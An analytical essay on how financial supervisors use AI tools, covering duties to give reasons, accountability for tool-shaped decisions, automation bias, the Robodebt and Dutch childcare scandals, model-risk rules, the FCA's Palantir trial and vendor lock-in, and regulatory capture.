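In the EU, the duty to give reasons is part of the right to good administration, which companies have as well as people. If the ECB makes a bank hold more capital, it must say why. Azzutti and Magalhães Batista, in *Challenges for AI-Enhanced Banking Supervision*, treat this duty as what allows a bank to understand and contest a decision and a court to review it. They would ban tools that supervisors can't meaningfully control or understand. This makes more sense as a ban on tools whose output supervisors can't check, because a literal reading might rule out every language model.

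EU data protection law also gives individuals a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the EU's Court of Justice, describes how an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the credit-assessment firm must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, but it could be appropriate to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. In the Shapley example, that means telling the firm being scored that its score would be 20 without A, which is more useful than telling it that A gets a credit of 30. If the credit-assessment firm claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court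 or data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer can see.

A bank can't use this right to learn about its risk score, because only individuals have the right. A candidate for the bank's board might be able to use it if a tool automatically rejected their application.

US agencies also have to justify their final decisions, and courts can overturn arbitrary ones. But according to ACUS's *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the duty to give reasons may require more transparency about an AI system when an agency decides a person's case, while an agency may legitimately want less transparency in enforcement. ACUS's nonbinding *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024) recommends that agencies tell a firm if a tool provided a "meaningful basis" for an inspection, audit or investigation, and that they give people a way to complain. Such a notice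 lets the firm know there is a tool to ask about, but doesn't explain the tool's output in any of the four senses.

In the US and Europe, the duty applies mainly to the decision at the end of a case, and courts rarely examine why an authority picked a firm for scrutiny. When an authority fines a lender, a judge can compare its finding with the evidence. An authority that selects a lender for inspection hasn't decided anything yet, and US law generally limits review to final actions. To assess whether the selection was reasonable, a judge would have to compare the lender with hundreds of others and know how many inspectors were available. If courts did review these selections, firms could also stall every inspection by suing. Engstrom and Ho found it unclear whether US courts could review enforcement algorithms at all, or whether an agency had to consult the public before adopting one. The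 Dutch claimants avoided this difficulty by challenging the legislation behind SyRI instead of any single risk report.

### Opaque tools for choosing whom to inspect

Many people would accept an opaque model for choosing which cases to examine first, provided that the authority then gathers its evidence afresh. Suppose inspectors visit a lender because of a score that nobody can explain, and find 40 bad loans graded as safe in its files. The authority bases its order to raise capital on those files, and the lender can dispute every one of them. The case would be just as strong without the score. Supervisors have always acted on hunches and anonymous tips, which can't be analysed mathematically either.

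The main objection is that selection itself burdens a firm. If an authority makes 300 visits a year and finds serious breaches on 60 of them, the other 240 lenders have still gone through an inspection. At 200 hours of staff time each, that comes to 48,000 hours. Engstrom and Ho note that the US Supreme Court has acknowledged that enforcement decisions can impose significant burdens on a defendant who is later vindicated, but hasn't treated those burdens as a legally recognised harm.

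Fresh evidence also can't reveal unfair selection. In the earlier example, where inspection records made group A look riskier than an identical group B, every case against group A could be sound. The unfairness appears only in the totals, so somebody has to look at them. CGAP cites a 2026 survey in which 59 per cent of financial authorities did not monitor AI for discrimination, exclusion or systemic bias. The evidence may not be entirely fresh either, because inspectors who know a lender has a high score may keep searching until they find something. To test for this, an authority could withhold the scores from some inspectors and see whether they find as much.

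The triage argument is therefore convincing when selection leads to a letter or a second look at a file. It is much weaker when selection leads to a month-long on-site inspection, or to a warning that other agencies and the police can see, as with SyRI. In those cases the authority should at least be able to defend its selections as a whole. Engstrom and Ho recommend comparing them with randomly chosen cases that staff decide without the algorithm, similar to the tests described earlier. This can show that a tool is going wrong even if nobody can explain its individual scores.

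It wouldn't tell an individual lender why the inspectors came. But the authority could list the main inputs behind the score after the visit, when it is too late for the lender to tidy up its files.

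## Who answers for a decision that a tool has shaped

A lender can learn from a list of the tool's main inputs why inspectors came, but not who must answer for the visit if it was a mistake. An official, or a body such as a board, is accountable for a decision if they have to justify it, someone else can overrule it, and they face consequences for getting it wrong. People outside the authority also need to be able to identify that official or body. An official who explains a decision that nobody can reverse is only providing information, and an authority has little reason to stop making mistakes if it can reverse them without anyone facing consequences.

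### A sound firm flagged and a failing firm missed

In the earlier example, an authority scores 1,000 small lenders for risk and visits the top 100. Lender A is sound, but it ranks 20th because it grew quickly after buying a rival. The inspectors misread its newly merged loan records, so the authority orders it to raise €2 million of capital.

Lender A has what it needs to challenge the order: a signed letter, a measurable cost, and usually a right to appeal to a court or tribunal, where the authority must give its reasons. The official who signed the order has to defend it, and the court or tribunal can cancel it. The official probably won't suffer much, but the authority may have to pay legal costs.

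The model ranks lender B 640th and the budget covers 100 visits, so nobody visits it. Eight months later it fails, having hidden bad loans for three years. People chose the model and set the budget, but nobody considered lender B individually and recorded a reason not to visit it. Lender B has no wish to complain that it wasn't visited. Its creditors lose money but don't know that the authority had scored it, and there is no order for a court to review.

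The law often protects supervisors from claims for damages too. In Britain, claimants generally have to prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving carelessness. After the bank BCCI collapsed in 1991, its liquidators sued its supervisor, the Bank of England, on behalf of thousands of depositors. They dropped the case in 2005, after 12 years. This protection makes sense because supervisors who could be sued over every failure would probably let banks take hardly any risks. But it leaves few ways to hold anyone responsible for lender B.

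Even a thorough review might not show that the model was wrong about lender B. If the model correctly gave each of the 900 unvisited lenders a 5 per cent chance of a serious breach, about 45 of them would still have one, so a single failure is very weak evidence that the model is wrong. But if random visits suggested that 90 of the 900 had serious breaches, the model would be badly wrong, and whoever was in charge of it should have to explain why nobody had noticed.

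US law has a partial remedy. When a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank must review that supervision, even if no one complains. After every failure or major fraud, an authority could similarly look up the scores its tools had given the lender and check what supervisors did with them.

The difference between the two lenders also affects how supervisors treat scores. Following the tool is safer for a supervisor's career whether the score is low or high. A supervisor who visits a low-scoring lender and finds nothing has to explain a wasted week, while one who stays away can blame the score if the lender fails. If the lender has a high score, the supervisor gets in trouble for ignoring it.

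### Do people catch a tool's mistakes?

Authorities usually respond to these worries by promising that people will make the important decisions. Resch's *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems* reports that Marlene Amstad, as chair of the Swiss supervisor FINMA, called for a "human in the loop" for all significant interventions. Human review helps only if the reviewer notices when the tool is wrong.

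Automation bias is the tendency to accept a tool's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation, as with lender A (an error of commission), or to miss a problem because the tool didn't flag it, as with lender B (an error of omission). Skitka and colleagues found both kinds of error in a simulated flight task in 1999. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that people with an automated aid also cross-checked less than people without one.

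More recent results are mixed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 per cent of trials. Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did so in 3.9 per cent. Those rates are fairly low, and the gap may mean training helps, although cadets differ from the public in many other ways. But the experiment measured only errors of commission, so it has no bearing on lender B.

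*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes another, more worrying experiment, by Sele and Chugunova. People monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were the least accurate, which is when intervening could have done the most good.

People can also overrule a tool too often. In 2019 Green and Chen gave participants files on criminal defendants awaiting trial and asked them for predictions, showing some participants an algorithm's risk score. Those participants still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. Other researchers have found "algorithm aversion", in which people discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when the advice is still better than the alternative.

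Suppose a tool gives 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers correct 60 of the wrong ones, which sounds impressive, but they also overturn 90 of the 900 right ones. The final decisions contain 40 + 90 = 130 errors, more than if nobody had reviewed anything. In general, if e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and w the share of right outputs that they overturn, review reduces errors only when

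c × e > w × (1 − e)

If a tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time, human review reduces the number of errors only when the share of the tool's mistakes that reviewers catch is more than nine times the share of its correct outputs that they overturn. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of the mistakes must therefore overturn fewer than 6.7 per cent of the correct outputs. Review that misses this standard might still be worthwhile if the mistakes it prevents are much more serious than the ones it adds.

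None of these participants were financial supervisors, who might do better because they know their firms and can ask them for more information. But supervisors also work with the same tool for years, and may come to trust it more as it keeps being right.

### Making review real

Reviewers need enough time to check each alert properly. An analyst who has to clear 60 alerts in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the analyst can do only 24 a day, and will either leave the other 36 or check all 60 badly. The manager who sets the target has more influence over the quality of the review than the analyst does.

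Reviewers also need the authority to disagree with the tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that they know they may override it and that doing so will not hurt their careers, even if it slows them down. It also recommends training that includes cases the tool is known to get wrong.

Information beyond the score is just as important. The same work suggests showing reviewers how confident the tool is, what drove its output and what its limits are. I would be wary of relying on this information alone, because all of it comes from the tool.

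 A supervisor also needs the lender's own file, and could write down a view of the lender before seeing the score.

Finally, the authority needs a record of overrides. CGAP recommends keeping logs, version histories and the reasons for decisions. For each case, the record could include the tool's score, what the supervisor decided and why, and what later happened to the firm. If a tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time and reviewers catch only a fifth of its mistakes, they should still make about 20 justified overrides in 1,000 cases. Having no overrides almost certainly means that nobody is really checking, while 200 could mean either careful review or many bad guesses, which the authority can tell apart only by looking at what happened to the firms.

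Reviewing the tool's flags does not help with lender B, because nobody reviews the 900 lenders below the cut-off. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes people "in the loop", who approve each decision, from people "on the loop", who step in when something looks wrong, and people "over the loop", who set the tool's objectives and review its overall results. Only somebody over the loop can answer for lender B. That person should be a named executive responsible for the cut-off, the random visits and the tool's record on firms it ranked low.

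### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Automation bias doesn't require machine learning. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. The official register of algorithms describes Avola as decision support, with the final decision left to the caseworker. But caseworkers may trust it too much because they think it simply applies the law, and they are the ones responsible for spotting its errors.

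Two welfare scandals, both the subject of official inquiries, show that accountability can fail badly even when people know they have been harmed. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, tried to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. Its software, which used no machine learning, divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared.

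Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Averaged over the year, that income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden income while on benefits. Staff had previously investigated such mismatches. Under Robodebt, the government automated much of the matching and debt calculation, and left recipients to prove the average wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

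The scheme was unlawful, and the government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The royal commission that reported in 2023 found that officials had received legal advice against averaging before the scheme began. Tribunal members later ruled in individual cases that an average didn't prove a debt, but the government neither appealed the rulings nor stopped the scheme. The tribunal members could overrule individual debts, but nobody made the people running the scheme respond to the rulings. A separate inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct, but it could not punish those who had left.

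From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit, and staff checked those with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. But officials decided whether to stop payments and demand money back, and they often reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. Fraud teams also pursued groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. For years the courts accepted the harsh reading of the law behind these demands. A parliamentary committee called the result an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month.

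Better software alone would not have prevented either scandal, because officials chose the unlawful method in Australia and the harsh recovery policy in the Netherlands. Banks can also defend themselves much better than people on benefits can, so a supervisor would struggle to issue thousands of bad orders for years without being stopped. A bank's lawyers offer no protection, though, when a supervisor overlooks the fact that the bank is failing.

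### The model-risk rules for banks

Supervisors have long told banks how to manage model risk, the danger of losses or bad decisions when a model is wrong or misused. In April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011. The table compares the new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), with its UK equivalent, *SS1/23* (2023) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

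| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks with approval to use their own models to calculate capital |
| Who answers | Clearly defined roles, from development to monitoring | A named senior manager, with the board ultimately responsible |
| Independent checking | "Effective challenge" by objective experts | Independent validation |
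| Generative AI | Excluded | Principles apply regardless of technology |
| Models from suppliers | Banks should validate and monitor them | Documentation must be good enough to validate the bank's use |

The American idea of effective challenge is useful well beyond banking. It requires a model's critics to have enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. A junior analyst who spots a flaw but can't get anyone to fix it does not provide effective challenge.

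The US guidance is weak in other respects. The agencies won't criticize a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, the tools that banks are adopting fastest. When it came out, the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

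The UK rules come closer to accountability in the full sense. *PS6/23* (2023) explains that the senior manager can delegate tasks but remains accountable for the overall framework. The PRA can also punish individual managers. In 2023 it fined a former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 for failing to manage a supplier properly before a disastrous computer migration. The model-risk rules are nevertheless expectations, and an amendment in *LIAF01/26* (2026) clarified that banks have 12 months to meet them after getting approval for their own capital models.

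Neither set of rules fits Robodebt well. The US definition of a model leaves out simple arithmetic and most software that follows fixed rules. The UK rules can cover rule-based methods that matter a lot to a business, but only if the methods are complex. Robodebt's calculation, which divided by 26, was too simple to qualify. An authority that copies these rules for its own tools should therefore choose which tools to cover by how much harm they could do.

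### The rules for supervisors' own tools

Few authorities have comparable rules for themselves. Resch cites the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, in which 37 per cent of authorities said they had no formal governance or ethics framework for AI in supervision, and 3 per cent had developed one specifically for suptech. Only 6 per cent conducted regular ethical audits, and 5 per cent published reports on how AI affects their supervisory decisions. Twelve per cent required training in ethical AI.

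The 37 per cent figure is less damning than it looks. According to Resch, 67 per cent of authorities were deploying, piloting or exploring AI, so about 33 per cent were doing none of these. If the two figures cover the same authorities, most of those without a framework may have had no AI to govern, and from 4 to 37 per cent of all authorities could have used or explored AI without one. The 3 per cent figure is more worrying, because it amounts to four or five of the 148 authorities surveyed.

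In the same survey, 54 per cent of authorities also said they lacked the capability to assess or oversee AI tools and models, according to Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global. These authorities will find it hard to challenge their own tools effectively, whatever their policies require.

Some authorities do have serious controls. Resch reports that the FCA's ethics framework requires independent evaluation of every AI use case before deployment. In 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. But AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects, so a score that only helps to choose whom to inspect may not qualify.

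FinTech Global's *Regulators’ AI tools face the accountability test* relays an argument from Sherlocq, which sells compliance software to financial firms, that regulators should hold their own tools to at least the standards they impose on those firms. The comparison isn't exact, because a bad model can directly lose a bank's depositors' money, whereas a supervisor's model often only determines which file somebody opens first. But a supervisor's model can affect every bank at once, and banks can't switch to another supervisor if the model is bad.

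Supervisors can correctly reply that ministers, auditors and parliaments already oversee them. This oversight sometimes works. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits for the US Congress, examined the models the Federal Reserve used to stress-test large banks. It found that the Federal Reserve paid too little attention to the risks of the models as a combined system, and recommended changes. British MPs have questioned the FCA in public about its work with Palantir.

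But each of these overseers has limits. Governments keep ministers out of individual supervisory decisions so that ministers can't protect favoured banks. MPs can ask about a failed bank, but they may not know that a model had ranked it 640th. Outside scrutiny also depends on honest answers. Australia's ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, and the royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office about the legal advice.

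Auditors are probably the most useful of the three because they can demand the records and test them, provided the authority has kept old scores, overrides and the reasons for them. Small authorities may not have enough specialists to build a tool and check it independently, but two of them could agree to check each other's tools.

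## Dependence on technology suppliers

Authorities that can't find enough specialists to build and check their own tools often buy them. Vendor dependence means that an authority cannot replace a supplier without serious cost or loss of function. An authority can use the same supplier for ten years without depending on it if another company could take over in a few months. Good tools create more dependence than bad ones, because losing a tool that supervisors ignore does little harm.

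### What makes a supplier hard to replace

Suppose an authority buys software to search its 20 million records about firms, people and complaints. Over three years, the software makes thousands of matches, such as identifying "J. Smith Ltd" and "John Smith Limited" as the same company, and staff correct many of its mistakes. If the software stores these links in a format that no other product can read, the authority can take its records to a new supplier but loses three years of work on them.

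Knowledge can be as hard to transfer to a new supplier as data. The current supplier's engineers may be the only people who know how the software makes its matches and which data feeds tend to break. A new supplier would have to learn this from scratch, and the outgoing one has little reason to help.

The supplier can take advantage of these obstacles when the first contract ends. Suppose a rival would charge £1 million a year for four years, but moving to it would cost £2 million. The existing supplier can then charge up to £1.5 million a year before the authority would save money by leaving. In general,

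highest price worth paying to stay = rival's yearly price + (cost of moving / years in the new contract)

If the authority could lower its moving costs to £400,000, the highest price would fall to £1.1 million. Preparing to leave can therefore save the authority money even if it stays.

A foreign supplier's home government may be able to order it to hand over data or, through sanctions, to stop serving a customer, regardless of the contract. Any supplier can also suffer an outage, go bankrupt or drop a product. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted British banks and the UK tax authority's website. An authority can work slowly for a week without its supplier if its staff still know the old procedures, but otherwise it may have to stop.

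Fixing one of these problems does not always fix the others. A British supplier with a closed data format removes most of the exposure to foreign law but is just as hard to leave. Open-source software running on an American cloud is easier to move but still exposed to American law.

### The FCA's trial of Palantir

The best-documented recent case in finance is a small trial by the UK's FCA. In early 2026 it tested software from Palantir, a US company whose products connect an organisation's separate databases so that staff can search and analyse them together. The FCA (2026) valued the contract at £375,001 in its award notice and asked for proof that a supplier could enable search "across all FCA datasets", including unstructured ones such as letters and notes. According to Berchem's *FCA trials cutting edge technology*, a law firm's commentary, the aim was to find out whether a single secure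 search could reveal patterns of financial crime much earlier. For example, a complaint about an adviser, an old case file and a suspicious transaction report might all contain the same phone number, but nobody would notice if they were stored in three separate systems.

The FCA had tried to solve a similar problem in 2021, when it awarded a contract for a "Search and Discovery" tool that would run in its cloud and connect to its main data platform (FCA, 2021).

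Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, told the Treasury Committee in March that several companies had bid for the 2026 trial. The award notice classes the contract as a call-off from a framework agreement, meaning the FCA bought from a list of suppliers approved in advance. Such purchases can be made with or without competition, so the classification alone does not show whether companies competed for the contract.

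Reports differ on when the trial began. The Stack, a technology news site, gives 30 January, the day the contract started. But the contract ran for 17 weeks, until 29 May, and the trial was to last only 12. The trial could have begun as late as 6 March, after a few weeks of preparation, and still finished on time. The press figure of "more than £30,000 a week" is the price divided by 12 weeks. Over the whole contract, the price was about £22,000 a week.

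Accounts of what Palantir could see conflict more seriously. Rusu told the MP Yuan Yang that Palantir would not work across all the FCA's datasets, and that its software would process only records the FCA chose to put into the trial's infrastructure. He then described those records as all the information the FCA uses to identify financial crime, including names, addresses and material from more than 20,000 social media sources. FStech's *Palantir wins FCA contract to analyse sensitive UK data*, citing The Guardian, also lists case files, reports of suspected wrongdoing and consumer complaints.

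These accounts are mostly consistent. The award notice describes what the FCA wanted a supplier to show was possible, and the trial used a smaller but still very sensitive part of the FCA's data. Rusu also said that Palantir would not have access to the "underlying intelligence". That is believable if it means that Palantir's staff were not supposed to read the records, but the company's software had to process them.

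### How far the safeguards went

The FCA made Palantir a data processor, which meant that under data protection law it could handle the data only on the FCA's instructions. The data had to stay in the UK. Palantir could not use them to train its products and had to delete them at the end. The FCA would keep the intellectual property in any insights from the trial, according to TechRadar's *'Very significant privacy concerns'*.

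The FCA also controlled the encryption keys, without which stored data are unreadable. Ian Phoenix, its director of data, technology and information, said in a statement quoted by The Stack that the regulator had "full autonomy" over them, whereas FStech mentions only the keys for the most sensitive data. In either case, controlling the keys gives limited protection, because search software normally has to decrypt a document to index its words. While the software is running, access permissions are the main barrier to the supplier's staff. Rusu told MPs that only staff with security clearance could work on the trial, which suggests that some of them would be close to the data.

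Yang asked what independent oversight there would be of how Palantir used the data. Rusu mentioned data-compliance certifications, the Official Secrets Act and the FCA's control of the trial's architecture. When Yang asked whether the auditing was in-house, Rusu said that it was, and that the FCA's supplier management teams did it. He named no outside auditor. These teams may well be able to spot somebody copying data out of a system the FCA controls, but they work for the organisation that chose the supplier and has an interest in the trial going well.

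Deletion also has limits, because a company's staff can still know how the FCA looks for insider dealing after the company has deleted every record. Michael Levi, a criminologist at Cardiff University quoted by FStech, thinks regulators have seriously under-used their data, but he also asks whether Palantir's owners might tip off friends about the FCA's methods. Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told MPs that misuse would break both the contract and the law, but that no major public body could be completely certain that every supplier would comply.

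Rusu's firmest assurance to the committee was that the CLOUD Act "does not apply", but Rusu gave no legal reasoning. This 2018 US law requires American communications and cloud companies to hand over data they possess or control when they receive a valid US legal order, even if the data are stored abroad. Hosting the data in the UK is therefore not enough to escape it. The FCA would have a better argument if Palantir only supplied software that ran on infrastructure the FCA controlled, because Palantir might then have nothing readable to hand over. Rusu also said that the data were in their own "S3 bucket". S3 is a storage service from Amazon, another American company, so the question of whether the Act applies would have come up whichever bidder had won.

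### Monopoly and the case for the best bidder

The MP John Glen worried that Palantir was becoming ubiquitous across government without offering the government a bulk discount, and asked how to stop it becoming a monopoly. The FCA's trial is a tiny part of Palantir's government work. *Revealed*, an investigation for the news site The Nerve (Colbert, 2026), puts the British state's spending and commitments with Palantir since 2014 at just over £992 million, including about £372 million not yet paid. Yet Palantir is not on the government's list of 36 strategic suppliers, each of which has an official who oversees its dealings with the whole of government.

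Rathi called this a "big strategic question" and hoped that global competition would stay vibrant. The FCA had not discussed the contract with other departments either, because, as Rusu put it, the procurement was "completely blind". Blind scoring protects against favouritism, but it also means that nobody asks how much the state already relies on the winner.

The FCA has been stricter with the firms it supervises. Reuters' *Britain's FCA defends Palantir contract award before lawmakers* notes that the FCA has warned them that relying heavily on a few large technology companies could create systemic risks. In reply to Glen, Rathi referred to the UK regime that lets financial regulators oversee suppliers that are critical to financial firms. But that regime exists to protect the financial system and doesn't limit how much the regulators themselves depend on a supplier.

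Glen also asked what would have happened if the FCA had excluded Palantir. Rathi replied that the trial would have been of lower quality, and told MPs, "That is the choice that you face." His claim about quality is almost true by definition, since the winner is the bidder with the highest score. It doesn't show how far behind the runner-up was or what the scores measured.

Suppose bidder A scores 90 for quality and 40 for how easily the authority could later leave, and bidder B scores 85 and 90. A wins on quality alone. If ease of leaving counts for a fifth of the total, A gets 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 = 80 and B gets 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 90 = 86. By choosing B, the authority would give up a little quality now to be able to leave much more easily in four years' time. It might reasonably ignore ease of leaving for a 12-week trial, but the result should not then settle who gets the long contract.

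Scoring every bidder on how easily the buyer could leave is also safer than excluding one supplier by name. The Foreign Office decides case by case whether the Procurement Act 2023 lets it exclude a supplier, including on national security grounds, according to a minister's written answer in UK Parliament's *Palantir* (2026). A supplier can also challenge a decision against it as unlawful. Palantir did so when the London mayor's policing office blocked a £50 million police contract, and has since settled the claim, according to Law360's *Palantir Ends London Mayor Row Over Blocked £50M Deal*.

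### After the trial

The contract was due to end on 29 May 2026. The FCA does not appear to have published the trial's results, and it is unclear whether Palantir received any further work. In October, Colbert listed the FCA among the bodies with "fresh contracts", but this may refer only to the trial, which began after The Nerve's previous count. The Treasury Committee raised the subject again that month, according to Investment Week's *Treasury Committee probes FCA leadership on whistleblower enquiry and Palantir relationship* (2026), though the word "relationship" in the headline doesn't establish that a contract was still running.

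The FCA's wider plans did move ahead. Officials had said in March that the trial could lead to broader use of AI, according to City AM's *FCA hands Palantir sensitive data in AI crime push*. In July the FCA published details of a contract for another proof of concept, to test whether AI could support its reviews of firms' financial resilience (FCA, *SREP (Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process) AI POC*, 2026). By October it was planning to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervision, Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reported. This would make losing a supplier more disruptive, because staff can still search without a search tool, though more slowly, whereas work done by agents would stop.

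A trial can also turn into a lasting purchase. According to *Project Libra*, a listing on the tender-tracking site Stotles, the FCA wanted testing it had used during a proof of concept to continue as an on-demand service in 2026. The listing gives the value as £447,620 and the supplier as Advai. Continuing a service that worked is fine, but the company that ran the trial starts with knowledge its rivals lack.

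Defence provides clearer evidence of what can happen later. In December 2025 the Ministry of Defence gave Palantir a new agreement without competition. A minister justified this by the need to "maintain continuity of critical Defence capabilities", according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026), meaning that the ministry could not safely interrupt a service it already had. Colbert reports that the ministry spent about £53 million with Palantir between the financial years 2015–16 and 2020–21, and £196 million in roughly the next five years, a rise from about £9 million a year to £39 million. Much of the rise may reflect greater use, so it doesn't show how far Palantir raised its prices.

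### Buying, building and sharing

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of what the same supervisory tool costs to buy, build or share. At the weekly price of the FCA's trial, a full year would cost about £1.6 million. This is only a rough guide, because trials include set-up work and suppliers sometimes discount them to win later business. If a specialist costs an authority £130,000 a year in pay and overheads, the same money would employ 12 people, slightly more than the team behind FINRA's deep-learning models.

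A large authority can afford an in-house team if it has several tools to keep the team busy. It also gains staff who understand those tools. The BIS working paper found that authorities relying entirely on outside suppliers were much less likely to be doing any work with AI. But hiring 12 specialists might take a year, and a small authority could end up depending on two employees instead of one company, with no contract obliging them to explain their code if they both resign.

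Building software in-house also removes less dependence than it seems to, because the software usually runs on a rented cloud. Rathi told the Treasury Committee that the FCA had chosen one big technology company for its cloud and used another for case management. Replacing either would probably disrupt far more of the FCA's work than the end of a search trial. McCluggage (2026), in *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government's real tech problem*, makes a similar point about government as a whole. An authority can reduce this dependence by using software that runs on more than one cloud, but it then gives up some convenient features that each cloud offers only to its own customers.

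Authorities can also buy the parts they can easily replace and keep control of the judgement. Supervisors do this with the purchased rating system by setting its parameters themselves. If the software company disappeared, the authority would need new software but would still know how it wanted to rate a bank.

Sharing tools spreads their cost, and few national authorities could have built the European Central Bank's collection alone. But the euro area's supervisors had the same banking rules and a common supervisor. Authorities without these would first have to agree on data formats, confidentiality and who decides what to build next. Such joint arrangements can lead to cost overruns and lawsuits, as happened with the Consolidated Audit Trail, which US exchanges and FINRA run together. A mistake in a shared tool can also affect every authority that uses it.

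For most authorities, whether to buy or build a tool probably depends on how unusual it is. Several companies can supply document search. A model of how local lenders hide bad loans is more specialized, and the knowledge that goes into it is worth keeping in-house. Buying AI from a company that the authority also oversees raises the further problem of regulatory capture.

### Contract terms that keep exit possible

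Most of the safeguards that the FCA publicised concern who can see the data and would do little to help it change supplier after several years. The first five terms in the table come from accounts of the FCA's trial, and the rest are terms an authority would want in a longer contract. The FCA's contract may contain some of these too.

| Term | Effect on confidentiality | Effect on exit |
|---|---|---|
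| Authority controls the encryption keys | It can cut off access to stored data | Very little |
| Data stay in the UK | Copies stay within reach of UK courts | None |
| No training on the data | Supplier can't build them into its products | None |
| Deletion at the end | Removes the supplier's copies | Harmful if the authority hasn't saved its work first |
| Authority owns the insights | Limits what the supplier can reuse | Helpful if it covers links and settings, and the authority has usable copies |
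| Regular export in an open format | None | A rival can load the data and the links |
| Full documentation and staff training | None | Others can learn to run the system |
| Cap on renewal prices | None | Limits what the supplier can charge a customer who can't yet leave |
| Handover period at a fixed price | None | Old service runs until the new one works |
| Break clause | None | Authority can leave early if a replacement is ready |

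If the authority ends the contract and the supplier immediately deletes everything, the authority loses the corrected matches between companies along with the sensitive records. The contract should therefore require the supplier to export the data before deleting it, and give the authority time to check that another system can read the export.

A break clause needs similar preparation, because a legal right to leave a contract is little use without a replacement ready. The National Health Service has a break clause in 2027 in its contract with Palantir, which could cost up to £330 million, for a platform that joins up health data. In June 2026 MPs urged the government to use the clause and either build a replacement or find a British supplier (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). That October the government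 agreed to write a strategy against lock-in that would make more use of open standards, but it would neither promise to use the clause nor rule it out (Science and Technology Committee, *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation*, 2026). By November it reportedly intended to extend the contract (Colbert and Chowdhury, *Nine reasons why the NHS should ditch Palantir*, 2026).

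An authority can test whether its contract terms work by rehearsing an exit. Once a year, it could load a sample of the latest export into a different product and ask staff who don't work with the supplier to repeat 50 old searches. If 48 of the searches return the same companies and connections, the authority could probably leave. If only 20 do, it knows which links or settings are missing and can seek them from the supplier while it still has a working service and some bargaining power.

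## Capture through tools, data and expertise

Capture is a lasting bias in an authority's judgement towards the interests of those it oversees. An authority is dependent on a supplier when that supplier is hard to replace, whether or not the authority oversees it. An authority that could replace its supplier within months may still be captured. The FCA's trial of Palantir mostly raised questions of dependence, because the FCA doesn't supervise Palantir.

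A captured authority accepts claims from the industry that it would question from anyone else, and keeps accepting them after evidence contradicts them. Unlike a corrupt official, who knowingly trades a decision for a reward, a captured official may take no reward and may sincerely believe that the industry is right. Because the industry sometimes is right, capture is hard to tell from honest persuasion. Suppose a bank shows its supervisors that a draft rule counts the same loan twice, and they change the rule. The bank gains, but this isn't capture, because the supervisors would have made the same change if a student had found the mistake.

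### Money, information and outlook

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit by offering politicians votes and money, which is known as material capture. One of his tests used the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks threatened the railways most on short journeys. Limits tended to be stricter in states where the railways' average haul was short, and looser in states where farmers owned many trucks.

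Firms can also capture a regulator by controlling what its officials know. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how companies can overwhelm an American agency with technical material, without having to lie. The agency has to deal with all of it, because a court may overturn a rule if officials ignored a serious comment, and public-interest groups can't afford to keep up. Bank supervisors face a version of this problem because they rely on banks for most of their information.

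*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes another form of capture, in which officials lean towards the views of people they identify with, people of higher status and people they know socially. This form needs neither money nor paperwork. An engineer who has just left an AI company for a government job may bring the company's view of which risks are serious.

All three forms are difficult to prove because people can dispute every part of a diagnosis of capture. Carpenter (2014) argued in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that a diagnosis needs an account of what the public interest required, and evidence that policy moved away from it towards the industry and that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about.

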